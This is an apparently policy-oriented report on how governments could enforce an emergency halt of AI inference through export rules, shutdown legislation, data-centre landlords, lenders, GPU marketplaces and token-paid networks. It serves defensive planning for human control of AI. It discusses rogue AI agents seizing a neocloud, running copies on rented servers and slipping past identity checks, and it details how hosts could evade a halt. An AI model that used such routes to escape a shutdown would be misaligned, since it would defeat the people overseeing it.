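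The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes that route by controlling the chips. It applies to data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes one on abroad, needs a licence if they know it will go into one of these data centres. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence too, and data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

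Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Data centres that share work over a network count together towards the threshold. A marketplace host with one server is far below it. But in the earlier estimate, the smallest owners needed to reach 99% of computing power had about 2,300 H100-equivalents each, and one of them would cross the threshold by renting a third of its chips to Chinese companies.

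The rule requires data centres to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an earlier chip-export rule from January 2026 requires licence applicants to list remote users from eight places, including China and Russia, and requires the buyer to screen its own customers.

These records would make a poor register of operators. A foreign data centre of any size does not need this kind of licence if it has no customers from the listed countries, and an American host that buys chips from an American dealer exports nothing. The records should be better for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips regardless of who the data centre's customers are. American-owned companies there are exempt, but exporters must report sales to them. The bureau should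 so learn of most new legal shipments to these five countries, but not of chips that arrived earlier.

The bureau could in principle adapt the same method to a halt by requiring a licence for chips in any foreign data centre that runs a named open-weight model. It could act quickly, since the November rule took effect three days after the bureau filed it, with public comments to follow. However, the stated penalty for an existing data centre that carries on without a licence is "future export restrictions", and a host that already has enough chips might not care.

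### What became of customer identification

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model. The rule was still unfinished in January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the executive orders it was based on.

The same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued a broader set of export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*. It required cloud companies to ask certain customers whether they planned to export a model. If a customer did, the cloud company had to apply for any licence needed or tell the customer to do so. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. Most of the remaining customer checks are attached to chip exports.

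Even a complete system of customer checks would not give the government a list of cloud companies, because each company would keep its own records. The checks would help more with workloads that move to another provider. If providers could share names, one could recognise a customer that another had just cut off for running a halted model.

### Two European powers

European law comes closer to reaching a small host. Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority can order a business to withdraw an AI system that poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The order can go to a company that only distributes or uses the system, whatever its revenue. Purely personal use is exempt. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. It is less clear whether a company that serves only a raw model, with no product built on it, is running a "system" in the Act's sense. The Act has separate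 rules for general-purpose models, and the main powers under those rules are over developers.

The EU has a much faster power to remove terrorist content. Under a 2021 regulation, a national authority can order a hosting company of any size to remove such content within one hour. If the company has never received an order, the authority must normally explain the procedure at least 12 hours in advance. Governments could not use this regulation to enforce a halt because it covers only content that incites or assists terrorism. But a law for AI models could copy its deadline and its advance contact with small companies.

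### Objections to a shutdown power

Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that the House bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, sides with Paul, who wanted a better understanding of the subject before Congress regulated it.

The House bill has some safeguards against this. The department must find that an incident has happened, consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, keep its order proportionate and report to Congress. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. It can be fined only after notice and a chance to be heard.

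The company has to obey the order while its request is pending. The department has five days to answer, and if it doesn't answer, the request fails. A large developer could survive a mistaken order lasting a week, but a small provider that earned most of its income from one model might not.

The bill addresses the worry about small firms mainly by leaving them out, which is also why it is so weak against an open-weight model. A duty that costs less to meet might suit them better. A provider with ten servers could reasonably be required to give the government an emergency phone number and switch off a named model when told to, without needing an elaborate shutdown system.

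Businesses also worry about losing a service they depend on, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises. The bill directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and suggests slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. But these provisions apply to the general rules the department writes beforehand, while an emergency order only has to be proportionate. If a halt covered all advanced inference, a backup model would not help a hospital, so exemptions would need to be agreed in advance.

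### The missing register, delivery system and deadline

Even with the legal power to order a halt, a government would need to know where to send its orders. SemiAnalysis's list of 323 GPU cloud providers is a commercial research product and does not include the individual hosts on marketplaces. The EU's cybersecurity agency keeps a registry of cloud and data-centre companies, with contact details and internet address ranges. However, the directive behind it generally exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover, and it does not require companies to report how many AI chips they have. A register for a halt would need the number and location of each operator's eight-chip servers, and the name of someone who can switch them off, including at night.

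The House bill would reach small hosts only through the company that receives an order, which must notify every operator and user of the system as far as practicable. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it, and a host that did receive the notice would not be obliged to stop.

The bill also sets no deadline in hours for a shutdown, though someone with a spare server ready can restart K2.6 in 15 to 80 minutes. The company must, "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights, send its notices and confirm that it has obeyed. The department could write a deadline into each order, but it might learn of the incident late, since companies would have 15 days to report one.

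A drill would show how far a government is from matching that. The department's cybersecurity agency could send a test message one weekend to the American companies on SemiAnalysis's list and count how many reply within an hour. This would presumably require no new law.

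## Acting through landlords, hardware lessors and lenders

A government without the power to order a neocloud to stop might get help from the companies the neocloud depends on. Neoclouds typically rent their buildings and borrow to buy their chips. A landlord that controls the power supply can stop a data centre within minutes. A lender usually has to wait weeks or months for a default, and would often prefer that the chips keep earning money. Lenders are therefore more useful for finding operators and setting conditions on new loans than for stopping a data centre quickly.

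### How CoreWeave pays for its chips

CoreWeave is the best documented neocloud because it files its accounts and major loan agreements with the American securities regulator. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, it ran 43 data centres at the end of 2025 in space leased or licensed from other companies, and had only begun to develop its own buildings.

The business depends on long contracts. Most customers commit for several years on "take-or-pay" terms, paying for the agreed capacity whether or not they use it. Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI placed a single order committing it to pay up to $6.5 billion by May 2031, and Meta placed one for up to $14.2 billion by December 2031. CoreWeave borrows against such contracts to buy chips, then repays the loans from the customers' payments.

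CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for example, covers a $3.1 billion loan signed in May to a subsidiary, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V. (DDTL stands for delayed draw term loan, which the borrower takes in stages.) The collateral, which the lenders can claim after a default, is nearly everything the subsidiary owns, including its chips, bank accounts and customer contracts. The lenders also have a claim on the subsidiary's shares, and CoreWeave itself guarantees the loan.

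Morgan Stanley administers this loan, and U.S. Bank holds the collateral for the lenders. Thirteen banks, including Citibank, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, arranged it. Several of the same banks and Blackstone's credit business also backed an $8.5 billion loan to CoreWeave in March (Latham & Watkins, 2026). A CoreWeave exhibit on Boardroom Alpha shows that the company transferred part of its OpenAI contract to another borrowing subsidiary.

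The landlords are harder to identify. The May agreement lists four data-centre contracts, but CoreWeave blacked out the other parties' names. Some landlords, including Core Scientific, Applied Digital and Galaxy, have announced their CoreWeave deals. For the rest, a government could ask Morgan Stanley, which had to receive copies of all four contracts before the loan could take effect.

### What a landlord can do

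CoreWeave warns investors that the owners of its data centres could end their contracts, stop providing services or shut a building. It also says it may not control the generators and fuel tanks in buildings it leases. A landlord that controls them can turn off both the grid supply and the backup. If CoreWeave controls them, the servers would keep running on generator power after the grid supply failed, until the fuel ran out.

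A landlord may also be able to disconnect the network cables. That would cut off outside users within seconds without damaging hardware, though someone inside the building could still use the models. It seems the better choice for stopping copies that an agent is running, because investigators could then examine the machines while they were still on.

The landlord's right to do any of this depends on the contract. The four contracts in the May agreement are a lease, a colocation licence (permission to keep equipment in someone else's data centre) and two service agreements. A lease generally gives the tenant a right to occupy the space, so the landlord may have to give notice before entering and go to court before locking the tenant out. Licences and service agreements usually leave the provider with more control. They often forbid unlawful use and let the provider suspend service for it,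 either immediately or after a warning. A planner would need to read each contract before relying on it.

A legal order to the neocloud would considerably strengthen the landlord's position, because a neocloud that ignored it would be using the building unlawfully. In a voluntary halt, a neocloud that kept running would break no law, so a landlord that cut its power would probably breach the contract and could owe large damages.

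Landlords also have lenders. Galaxy Helios I LLC's *Credit Agreement* (2025) shows a Galaxy subsidiary borrowing from Deutsche Bank. A landlord that shuts out its main tenant may lose the rent it needs to repay such a loan. The landlord would be more likely to act if it received its own order and legal protection for obeying it.

Cutting power best suits a halt on all advanced inference, which would cover nearly everything in the neocloud's rooms. If the target is one open-weight model, cutting power would also stop a lot of permitted work. The same is true of a closed model whose developer refuses to comply, unless the developer rents whole rooms or buildings.

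A landlord could also help if an agent took over a neocloud, as Sutskever fears. Even if the agent locked the neocloud's staff out of the software that manages the servers, a technician with access to the circuit breakers could still cut the power.

### What lenders and lessors can do

Lenders can demand full repayment only after a default. CoreWeave's May agreement sets different waiting periods for different events.

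| Event | Wait before it allows lenders to act |
|---|---|
| A customer contract or data-centre lease ends early and completely | None, after any notice period in that contract |
| The subsidiary misses a scheduled loan repayment | About 30 days, in which CoreWeave can put in money |
| The subsidiary suspends a customer contract without the lenders' consent, and this would seriously harm its business | 30 days to put it right |
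| A customer contract or lease is suspended for any reason, or a court blocks it | 90 days to find a replacement |

If a landlord suspended its contract during a halt, the subsidiary would have 90 days to replace it with a similar one. If the halt covered every data centre, the subsidiary could not find a replacement, but the lenders still could not act during those 90 days.

After a default, enough of the lenders must ask Morgan Stanley to act before it can demand repayment of the whole debt and direct U.S. Bank to enforce the claim on the collateral. CoreWeave could argue that a default resulting from a halt would not trigger these remedies, because the clause refers to defaults "caused by" the subsidiary or the companies under it, and the government or the landlord had caused this one.

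Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which the American states have adopted, a lender with a claim on equipment can take it away after a default or make it unusable where it stands. The lender does not need a court's permission if it can act without a breach of the peace. Much the same rule applies to hardware lessors, which own chips and lease them to a neocloud. So a lender or lessor could in principle disable thousands of chips in their racks.

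In practice, a lender or hardware lessor would need the neocloud or the landlord to let it in to seize the hardware. If they refused, it would have to go to court, which could take weeks or longer. The neocloud could cause further delay by filing for bankruptcy, which normally stops creditors from seizing property until the court allows it.

Some lenders can also take over the business. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a June 2025 loan of $5 billion to xAI. If xAI defaults, the lenders can take control of its Colossus cluster near Memphis and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money. This right is meant to keep the chips running under new management, so it could easily work against a halt.

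### Why lenders might resist a halt

The May agreement requires the subsidiary's operating income over any three months to be at least 1.35 times its loan payments. If a halt wiped out one month's income, this ratio would fall by about a third, so the subsidiary would fail the test unless it had previously been earning slightly more than twice its loan payments. CoreWeave could cover the shortfall with its own money, but that would be harder if the halt hit all its subsidiaries at once.

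Lenders could fare much better if the customers stop first rather than the neocloud. If Microsoft or OpenAI left the chips it rents from CoreWeave idle, take-or-pay terms would normally oblige it to keep paying, and CoreWeave's loan would be safe. But if CoreWeave stopped supplying the chips, its customers might be entitled to withhold payment. A planner who wants a voluntary halt should therefore approach the large customers before the neocloud.

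The lenders could also block CoreWeave from joining a voluntary halt, because the subsidiary needs their consent to suspend a customer contract if the suspension would seriously harm its business. Getting that consent could be slow. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes the May loan as the first of its kind that a wide range of investors can buy and trade, so the lenders at the time of a halt may not be those who signed.

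It would be better to settle this beforehand. Lenders could agree that a borrower which stops work during a recognised halt has not defaulted, and could postpone repayments until it restarts. In March 2020, American bank regulators similarly urged banks to work with borrowers hurt by the pandemic. Regulators have less influence over private credit funds, which are now important lenders to AI companies.

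Lenders could go further and require borrowers to obey halts. CoreWeave's agreement already forbids the subsidiary from using the loan in ways that violate sanctions, and breaking that promise is an immediate default. A clause about halt orders could work the same way. Lenders would probably not add one unless regulators required all of them to, since a borrower could go to a competitor with easier terms.

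New loans will offer many chances to add such clauses. CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, and it will not borrow without collateral for now, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). Its next loans will therefore probably come with detailed conditions like those in the May agreement. Another neocloud, Nebius, took a 364-day loan from Citi in October, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Nebius must repay or replace that loan when it comes due, and a new lender could then set new terms.

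Lenders on CoreWeave's newer loans also have a reason to care who its next customers are. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) says this loan runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three. When those contracts end, CoreWeave can renew them or rent the chips to someone else, subject to criteria in the loan agreement. The criteria could include a promise from each new customer to comply with halts.

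### How many neoclouds a few banks could reach

A few banks are involved in loans to more than one of these companies. Morgan Stanley arranged loans for both CoreWeave and xAI. Citi and Deutsche Bank helped arrange CoreWeave's May loan, and Citi has also lent to Nebius and Deutsche Bank to Galaxy. Talks with these three banks would therefore involve lenders to three major chip owners and a landlord, Galaxy. CoreWeave and xAI together owned about 24% of the computing power outside the hyperscalers at the end of 2025.

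That figure overstates the banks' influence, because these loans cover only part of each company's fleet and a bank that arranges a loan may sell it on. The method also works less well for smaller neoclouds. They may borrow from local banks, private funds or equipment dealers, so a planner could end up with almost as many lenders to contact as neoclouds. Nobody seems to have published a count matching landlords and lenders to the 323 providers that SemiAnalysis tracks.

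Even so, lenders' records could help a government build the register of operators it lacks. An American lender that takes equipment as collateral usually files a public notice, called a financing statement, that names the borrower and describes the property. Anyone can search these notices, though a description as broad as "all assets" doesn't show whether the borrower owns any AI chips. A regulator with access to the loan files could learn more, including how many servers a neocloud has and where it keeps them. Under the May loan agreement, for example, the lenders were to receive purchase orders for the new equipment before paying out the later stages of the loan. The agreement also provides for reports on installation and operation.

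Nvidia could also make halt clauses a condition of further support for neoclouds, but it has little reason to volunteer because it earns its money by selling chips. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank because it supports both its customers and the demand for their services. The more than $170 billion in the title is about eight times CoreWeave's entire debt at the end of 2025, which Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025* (2026) puts at $21.4 billion.

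### Operators without a landlord or lender

An operator that owns its building and paid for its chips in cash has no landlord or lender to put pressure on it. Universities that bought servers with grants and kept them on campus often fit this description, as do companies with a few servers in their own offices. Owners of smuggled chips in China may have landlords and lenders, but a Western government could not easily influence them.

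An operator with no debt can still be reached if it keeps its servers in a commercial data centre. A company that bought ten servers outright, for example, still depends on the data centre for power and a network connection. These data centres are probably more useful than banks for reaching the smallest operators.

People who host machines at home are the hardest to reach this way. Many own the hardware outright, and a landlord who rents out a house has no way to turn off a single computer in it. The electricity company could disconnect the building, but that would also cut off the lights and perhaps the heating.

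Most of these fleets are small, so they matter mainly when the aim is to stop one open-weight model.

### What happens to the chips when a neocloud fails

Several neoclouds may fail even without a halt. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports that interest cost CoreWeave $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 23% of its revenue. CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of unfilled orders, so smaller companies without such contracts are probably in more danger. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' growing concern about the industry's debts.

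Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, quotes Elon Musk's prediction of "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. Musk isn't a neutral observer, because his company SpaceX competes with them for tenants. But Feeley supports the prediction by pointing out that chips can lose value faster than their owners repay the loans on them. One index of H100 rental prices fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025.

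When a neocloud fails, its chips remain. An expert interviewed by Kulp (2026), in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, expects a failing neocloud's assets to be sold or to come under new control, probably at a lower price. Feeley expects most of the value to be in buildings with a working power connection, and thinks financially strong companies with their own power will buy the rest cheaply. If so, failures would reduce the number of operators and make a halt easier.

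The lenders have a claim on the subsidiary's shares, so they could keep its chips and contracts together by selling the whole subsidiary to a single buyer. The newest systems also tend to stay where they are, because some hold 72 chips in one liquid-cooled rack that few small buyers could house.

Older eight-chip servers are easier to split up. A failed neocloud with 8,000 H200s would have 1,000 of these servers. Selling them in lots of ten, rather than all together, could replace one operator with 100, each able to run ten copies of Kimi K2.6 or five of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A planner would then have to find all the buyers instead of contacting one company.

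McNulty doubts that lenders could run a large cluster well without its original staff, partly because about 9% of data-centre GPUs fail each year. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, that is nearly 50 failures a day. Small buyers would have much less trouble, since about 47% of eight-GPU servers would go a full year without losing a GPU if failures were independent.

Demand for the chips also affects who ends up with them. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reported in August that CoreWeave had almost nothing left to rent in the near term, so a lender that seized a cluster then could probably have rented out all of it. During a long halt on all advanced inference, lawful tenants would have little use for the chips, and the best offers might come from buyers in countries outside the halt or from people who planned to ignore it. A halt that bankrupted neoclouds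 could move their chips to operators that are harder to reach.

In an American bankruptcy, a court normally has to approve the sale of a company's main assets, so a government could ask the court to delay the sale or to allow only a buyer that has agreed to the halt. A lender that repossesses chips outside bankruptcy can usually sell them without a court's approval, so a halt law would need to require the lender to report each buyer and where the servers went.

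## Stopping rentals on GPU marketplaces

Landlords and lenders have little leverage over someone who rents out a paid-off server from home or a small office. But many such people find customers through a GPU marketplace, and the company that runs it can stop new rentals at once and probably end most current ones within minutes. The server owners would still have working machines, so a planner also needs the marketplace's records of who they are.

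### One rental on Vast.ai

Vast.ai, a Californian company, rents out machines that belong to other people, called hosts. A new host opens an account, accepts a hosting agreement and installs Linux, Nvidia's drivers and Vast.ai's hosting software. The host also sets up the router so that renters can connect directly to the machine. The hosting software stays in contact with Vast.ai's servers and carries out commands from them.

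The host then lists the machine with a price, an end date and the smallest number of chips it will rent out separately. An eight-chip server can serve one customer or be split among as many as eight. Vast.ai has over 10,000 listings, but one machine can appear in several. Each rental fixes the price and end date for that customer. The host can take the listing down or charge the next customer more, but has agreed to keep the machine running until the last rental on it ends.

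*Understanding Verification* explains that Vast.ai's software automatically labels some machines "verified" based on their reliability, hardware and speed and on what renters want, so the label doesn't show that Vast.ai has checked the owner. Vast.ai looks more closely at data centres that apply for its "Secure Cloud" category, collecting documents on the company's ownership, identity and source of funds, according to *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*.

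Renters pay in advance and need only an email address and a credit card or cryptocurrency. Stripe processes card payments, so Vast.ai never sees the card numbers. The renter picks a machine and a template that specifies what software to run, and the hosting software starts it in a container. Renters pay by the second and can end the rental at any time. If their credit runs out, the rental stops automatically. According to its guide *Billing*, Vast.ai updates balances every few seconds.

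Renters often don't find out whose machine they are using. *Vast.ai*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for SemiAnalysis's 2025 ratings, describes renting a machine and learning only that it was in Czechia. The reviewers had to look up its internet address to guess which company was behind it. Hosts on Vast.ai also have no established way to message renters.

### Runpod and Hydra Host

Runpod also built part of its business on individual hosts, but it has stopped accepting new ones. Those who remain must pass an identity check, and the larger ones must sign a contract, according to Runpod's *Community Cloud host program*. Runpod should therefore be able to tell a government who its hosts are. Its customers, who choose a region and one of two security levels, know much less about the hosts. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Runpod* that some customers said getting a good machine felt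 like roulette.

Hydra Host is a broker that finds servers in other companies' data centres. When Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested it for *Hydra Host*, it had eight-chip H200 servers available in India, Japan and Washington, and H100 servers in Vietnam. Any of these servers could hold Kimi K2.6. Customers had to pay for a week in advance, and again it was hard to tell who owned the machines.

A broker like this presumably deals with far fewer suppliers than Vast.ai does, and they are mostly businesses with staff it can reach by phone. Stopping a rental may be harder, though. A customer who rents a whole server usually controls its operating system and can remove any software the broker installed. The broker would then need access to the server's remote power control or help from the data centre.

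Some marketplace hosts are companies that a planner would contact anyway. Nanos, Nishball and Patel's *GPU.net* traced one machine on that marketplace to Hyperstack's data centre in Montreal and another to Sharon AI's in Melbourne. A planner could do the same without a marketplace's help by renting one machine from each supplier for a few minutes and looking up its address. Vast.ai's search lets users filter by type of chip. But this method finds only machines with free chips, and when chips are scarce, most of the good ones are already rented.

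### What happens when the platform halts rentals

Vast.ai can stop new rentals without any action by the hosts. A rental begins when the company's servers turn an offer into a contract, so the company can block this step for all machines or only for eight-chip servers.

To end a rental that is already running, the platform has to send a command to the host's machine. *Vast.ai Documentation* lists commands that renters can use to restart or destroy their own containers, and some of these commands run stop commands on the host's computer. Vast.ai can presumably send the same commands for any rental, and the host doesn't have to do anything.

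A host who wants to resist the halt can disconnect the hosting software from Vast.ai. Renters connect directly to the machine, so a container could keep working afterwards. Vast.ai would notice the disconnection. Instructions for AI agents that use Vast.ai, reproduced on the website SkillsMP, say that "offline" means a host has disconnected from the company's servers. Inspectors should prioritize any eight-chip server that went offline in the first minutes of a halt, although some will just have lost power.

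Setting a renter's usable balance to zero stops rentals much faster than refusing new deposits, because it triggers the automatic stop. If the platform only refuses new deposits, a renter with $10,000 in credit could keep eight H200s running for eight days at the late-November price of $6.53 per chip-hour. The platform would also have to turn off automatic top-ups and, on Vast.ai, transfers of credit to other users.

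Runpod runs its billing every five minutes. When a customer's balance reaches zero, it stops all of their containers and permanently deletes the data in any without separate network storage. This could destroy months of a harmless customer's work, along with any evidence investigators wanted. A direct stop command seems better if the platform can send one without deleting data. For copies that an agent is running, pausing might be better still. The instructions on SkillsMP list a "frozen" state that keeps the contents of a container's memory.

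Contracts with renters are unlikely to prevent a marketplace from stopping rentals. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, from an archive of companies' terms, quotes Runpod's right to end anyone's access at any time, without cause, once it gives notice. San Francisco Compute's *Terms of Service* let it suspend an account without notice. But hosts have promised to keep their machines running, and they lose reliability points if they restart one during a rental. A marketplace that joined a halt would have to release them from that promise and suspend the reliability scoring.

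### Finding the hosts afterwards

After rentals stop, a host can uninstall Vast.ai's software and list the same machine on another marketplace, advertise it on a forum, or sell access to a model directly. Vast.ai's records are the best chance of finding these machines again, so the company should copy those records before it announces anything. They probably show each machine's chips and internet address, and its host's email address and earnings.

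A marketplace may not have a host's legal name, so a government would have to ask the payment companies as well. Vast.ai pays hosts through Stripe, PayPal or Wise. According to its *Guide to Taxes*, it collects a tax form itself only from American hosts who use Wise, and it provides no tax documents to hosts abroad. The payment companies are likely to know the name because they have to check whom they are paying. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of Voltage Park, another marketplace, says that Stripe asks American hosts for their social security number to verify their identity.

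The payment companies could also help track hosts who move to another marketplace. QuickPod, a smaller rival of Vast.ai, also uses Stripe and PayPal, according to its *Payouts & Taxes*, so a host who switched might well be paid by the same company under the same name. This would not work for a host who took cryptocurrency directly from renters.

Vast.ai also has some financial leverage over hosts. It pays them on a Friday after each pay period ends, and a new host waits two weeks for the first payment. If the pay period is a week, a host with one fully rented H200 server would usually be owed about $9,000 or more at November's prices, before Vast.ai's commission. The company could withhold that money from hosts who disconnected to avoid the halt, but this would become less effective after the first few weeks. Paying hosts a small fee to stay connected and idle might work for longer, and would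 let Vast.ai keep monitoring the machines.

Stopping a rental also leaves the renter's files on the host's disk. This matters little for an open-weight model, which the host could download anyway, but much more for a closed model's stolen weights, because the host may now have a copy. Vast.ai can order the machine to delete the container but cannot know whether the host copied the files first, so investigators would need to reach the host and examine the disk.

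### Whether anyone can see which model a renter runs

If a halt covers only one open-weight model, somebody has to find out which rentals are using it.

Vast.ai could start by checking its billing records for signs that a renter is running K2.6, since it charges separately for chips, disk space and every byte sent or received. Running K2.6 requires a server with enough memory, at least 500 GB of disk space and, normally, a download of about the same size. A search for rentals that match all three would give Vast.ai a short list without anyone looking inside a container. Some rentals on the list would be false alarms, since other models have files of a similar size, and the search would miss renters who had compressed the model further.

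The next clue is how the container starts. The template shows which software the container uses, and the start command often includes the model's name, though renters who expect a search can change it. The template may reveal little about the model, because a program such as vLLM can serve hundreds of them.

The host can usually look further. A container keeps renters apart, but the machine's owner has administrator rights and can read all the files and memory on it. Vast.ai tells customers that hosts have "limited incentive" to do this, because misusing data would damage their reputation. That may be true, but it doesn't technically prevent hosts from looking. Asking thousands of hosts to search their customers' files would be a serious invasion of privacy. A less intrusive option would be for the hosting software to compute a fingerprint of each very large file and compare it with the fingerprints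 of the banned weights. This would catch only people who hadn't tried to hide the weights, since changing one number in a file changes its fingerprint.

Encrypting the machine's memory hides most of this from the host. The processor uses a secret key to encrypt everything that the renter's virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) writes to memory. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips can also block outside access to their own memory and encrypt the data they exchange with the processor. The host can still turn the machine off but can't see what it is doing.

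| Evidence | Ordinary container | Virtual machine with encrypted memory |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, disk space and traffic | Visible to platform and host | Visible to platform and host |
| Start command and logs | Usually visible to both | Hidden unless the renter shares them |
| Weights file | Readable by the host | Hidden if the renter also encrypts the disk |
| Prompts and answers | Readable by the host, with some effort | Hidden if the renter also encrypts the connection |

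Encrypted machines can provide evidence through attestation, in which their chips sign a statement about the firmware and software they started with. *Verifying Deployment*, a guide from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, shows customers how to check that a GPU is genuine, runs verified firmware and has its debugging mode switched off. A government could let some rentals continue if attestation showed that the rented machines were running approved software. That software would have to check the weights before loading them, because a genuine GPU with correct firmware can run any model.

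For now, few marketplace rentals of large servers are likely to be encrypted in this way. Such encryption normally requires a virtual machine, and Vast.ai's guide *VMs* advises hosts with several data-centre GPUs not to offer virtual machines yet, because the GPUs communicate less well in them. Runpod also puts its customers in containers rather than virtual machines. Even without encryption, a host who sees a model running may not know who is using it or why, as with the public application on Modal that OpenAI's agents used in July.

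### When the renter is an AI agent

Evaluations published in 2025 found that AI agents could start rented machines once they had an account, but struggled with identity checks. Models have improved a great deal since then, and an agent with some cryptocurrency and an email address would not face an identity check from Vast.ai itself, though the payment company might require one. Runpod forbids banned customers from opening new accounts, as ConductAtlas also records, but this rule is hard to enforce against someone with a new email address and card.

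The November chip rule gives marketplaces little reason to check renters more carefully, because independent hosts probably don't work together closely enough to count jointly towards the threshold Morrison Foerster describe.

Spending limits may slow an agent down more than the sign-up process. By default, a Runpod account can spend up to $80 an hour. At the market rate, eight H200s cost about $52 an hour and sixteen cost $104, so a new account could rent enough to run K2.6 but not Kimi K3.1 Pro. An agent could open several accounts, but it would then have to link servers rented under different names. Marketplaces could make this harder by requiring an identity document to rent a whole eight-chip server, which would not affect people renting one or two gaming cards.

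## Stopping token-paid and volunteer inference networks

Some owners of AI servers join a network that pays them in cryptocurrency for running models, or one that pays nothing, instead of using a marketplace. These networks usually call themselves decentralized, but whether anyone can switch one off depends on who handles its requests. On Chutes, one of the best-known token-paid networks, every request passes through one company's servers, so that company could probably end the service within minutes. Gonka has no such company, so to stop it a planner would have to win a vote among its hosts or reach them one by one.

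### How Chutes handles a request

Chutes runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in cryptocurrency for AI work. Bittensor's main currency is TAO, but the network is divided into markets called subnets, each with its own token. Chutes is subnet 64. It owns no data centres, according to *How a Handful of Idealists Built the World’s Largest Open-Source Inference Provider*, published by the Bittensor news site TAO Daily. The chips belong to independent hosts, whom Bittensor calls miners.

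Chutes controls what runs on these machines. It packages each model's serving program in a container image and signs the image. *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, by the Chutes engineer Agar, describes how a host runs these images. The host starts an enclave, a virtual machine with encrypted memory, and the host's chips sign an attestation of the software in it. Chutes' servers check the attestation and, if it shows the expected software, release the passphrase that unlocks the enclave's disk. The enclave then accepts only images that Chutes has signed.

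When a customer sends a request, a central server called the validator picks a machine running the model and forwards the request in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer. In an optional mode, the customer's own computer encrypts the request, so Chutes can't read the prompt either. But according to Chutes' *End-to-End Encrypted AI Inference with Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the customer must first ask Chutes which machines are available, and the encrypted prompt still travels through Chutes' servers.

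Chutes' *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* (2025) explains that the validator can also request a fingerprint of a random piece of the model's file from a host at any moment. The validator removes hosts that fail the check or don't respond.

Hosts earn newly created units of their subnet's token, which they can trade for TAO. Each subnet's validators score its hosts, and the scores determine each host's share of the pay. Until February 2025, the 64 validators with the most TAO staked to them decided how much new TAO each subnet received, as FalconX's *State of Bittensor* describes. Now the amount depends on the market price of the subnet's token. Since October 2026, a subnet's owner has been able to change how the new tokens are split among the owner, validators and hosts, though Bittensor guarantees hosts at least 33%.

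### Who could stop what on Chutes

Chutes can take a single model out of service, and has often done so to save money. It can also close the gateway altogether. The serving programs on hosts' machines accept requests only from the validator, as Chutes explains in its security documentation, so they would then sit idle even if every host wanted to continue.

The enclaves protect customers' privacy, but they also give Chutes more control over its hosts. If Chutes withheld the passphrase, a host that restarted its machine couldn't reopen the enclave. Some models may run outside enclaves, without this added control. In June, Agar's *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris* reported that everything had moved into enclaves, but Chutes' *Secure, Private, and Isolated Compute* counted only 17 of 25 models marked as running in them on 1 December.

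A government could send an order to Chutes Global Corp, the company that develops Chutes, even though Chutes says on its *Blog* that it has no chief executive or central decision maker. If the company refused, Google might be able to disrupt the service by cutting off AlloyDB, the Google Cloud database that the validator relies on. Chutes left its previous cloud provider after a steep price rise, so it could presumably move again, but the move would probably take more than a day.

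| Who acts | What they could stop | How fast | What would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | One model, or the whole service | Minutes | The hosts' machines |
| Google, as supplier | The validator and gateway | Minutes to hours | The hosts' machines; Chutes could rebuild elsewhere |
| Bittensor's core developers | Token payments | 15 minutes in 2024 | Chutes' service, until hosts leave |
| Other Bittensor validators | Part of a host's pay, through low scores | Hours to days | The service, and pay from other validators' scores |
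| Large token holders | Part of the value of hosts' pay, by selling the subnet's token | Hours to days | The service, with fewer hosts |
| Exchanges | Hosts' easiest way to turn tokens into money | Hours to days | Private sales and other exchanges |
| Data centres | Every host in the building | Minutes | Hosts elsewhere, which take over the requests |

Most of the times in the table are estimates.

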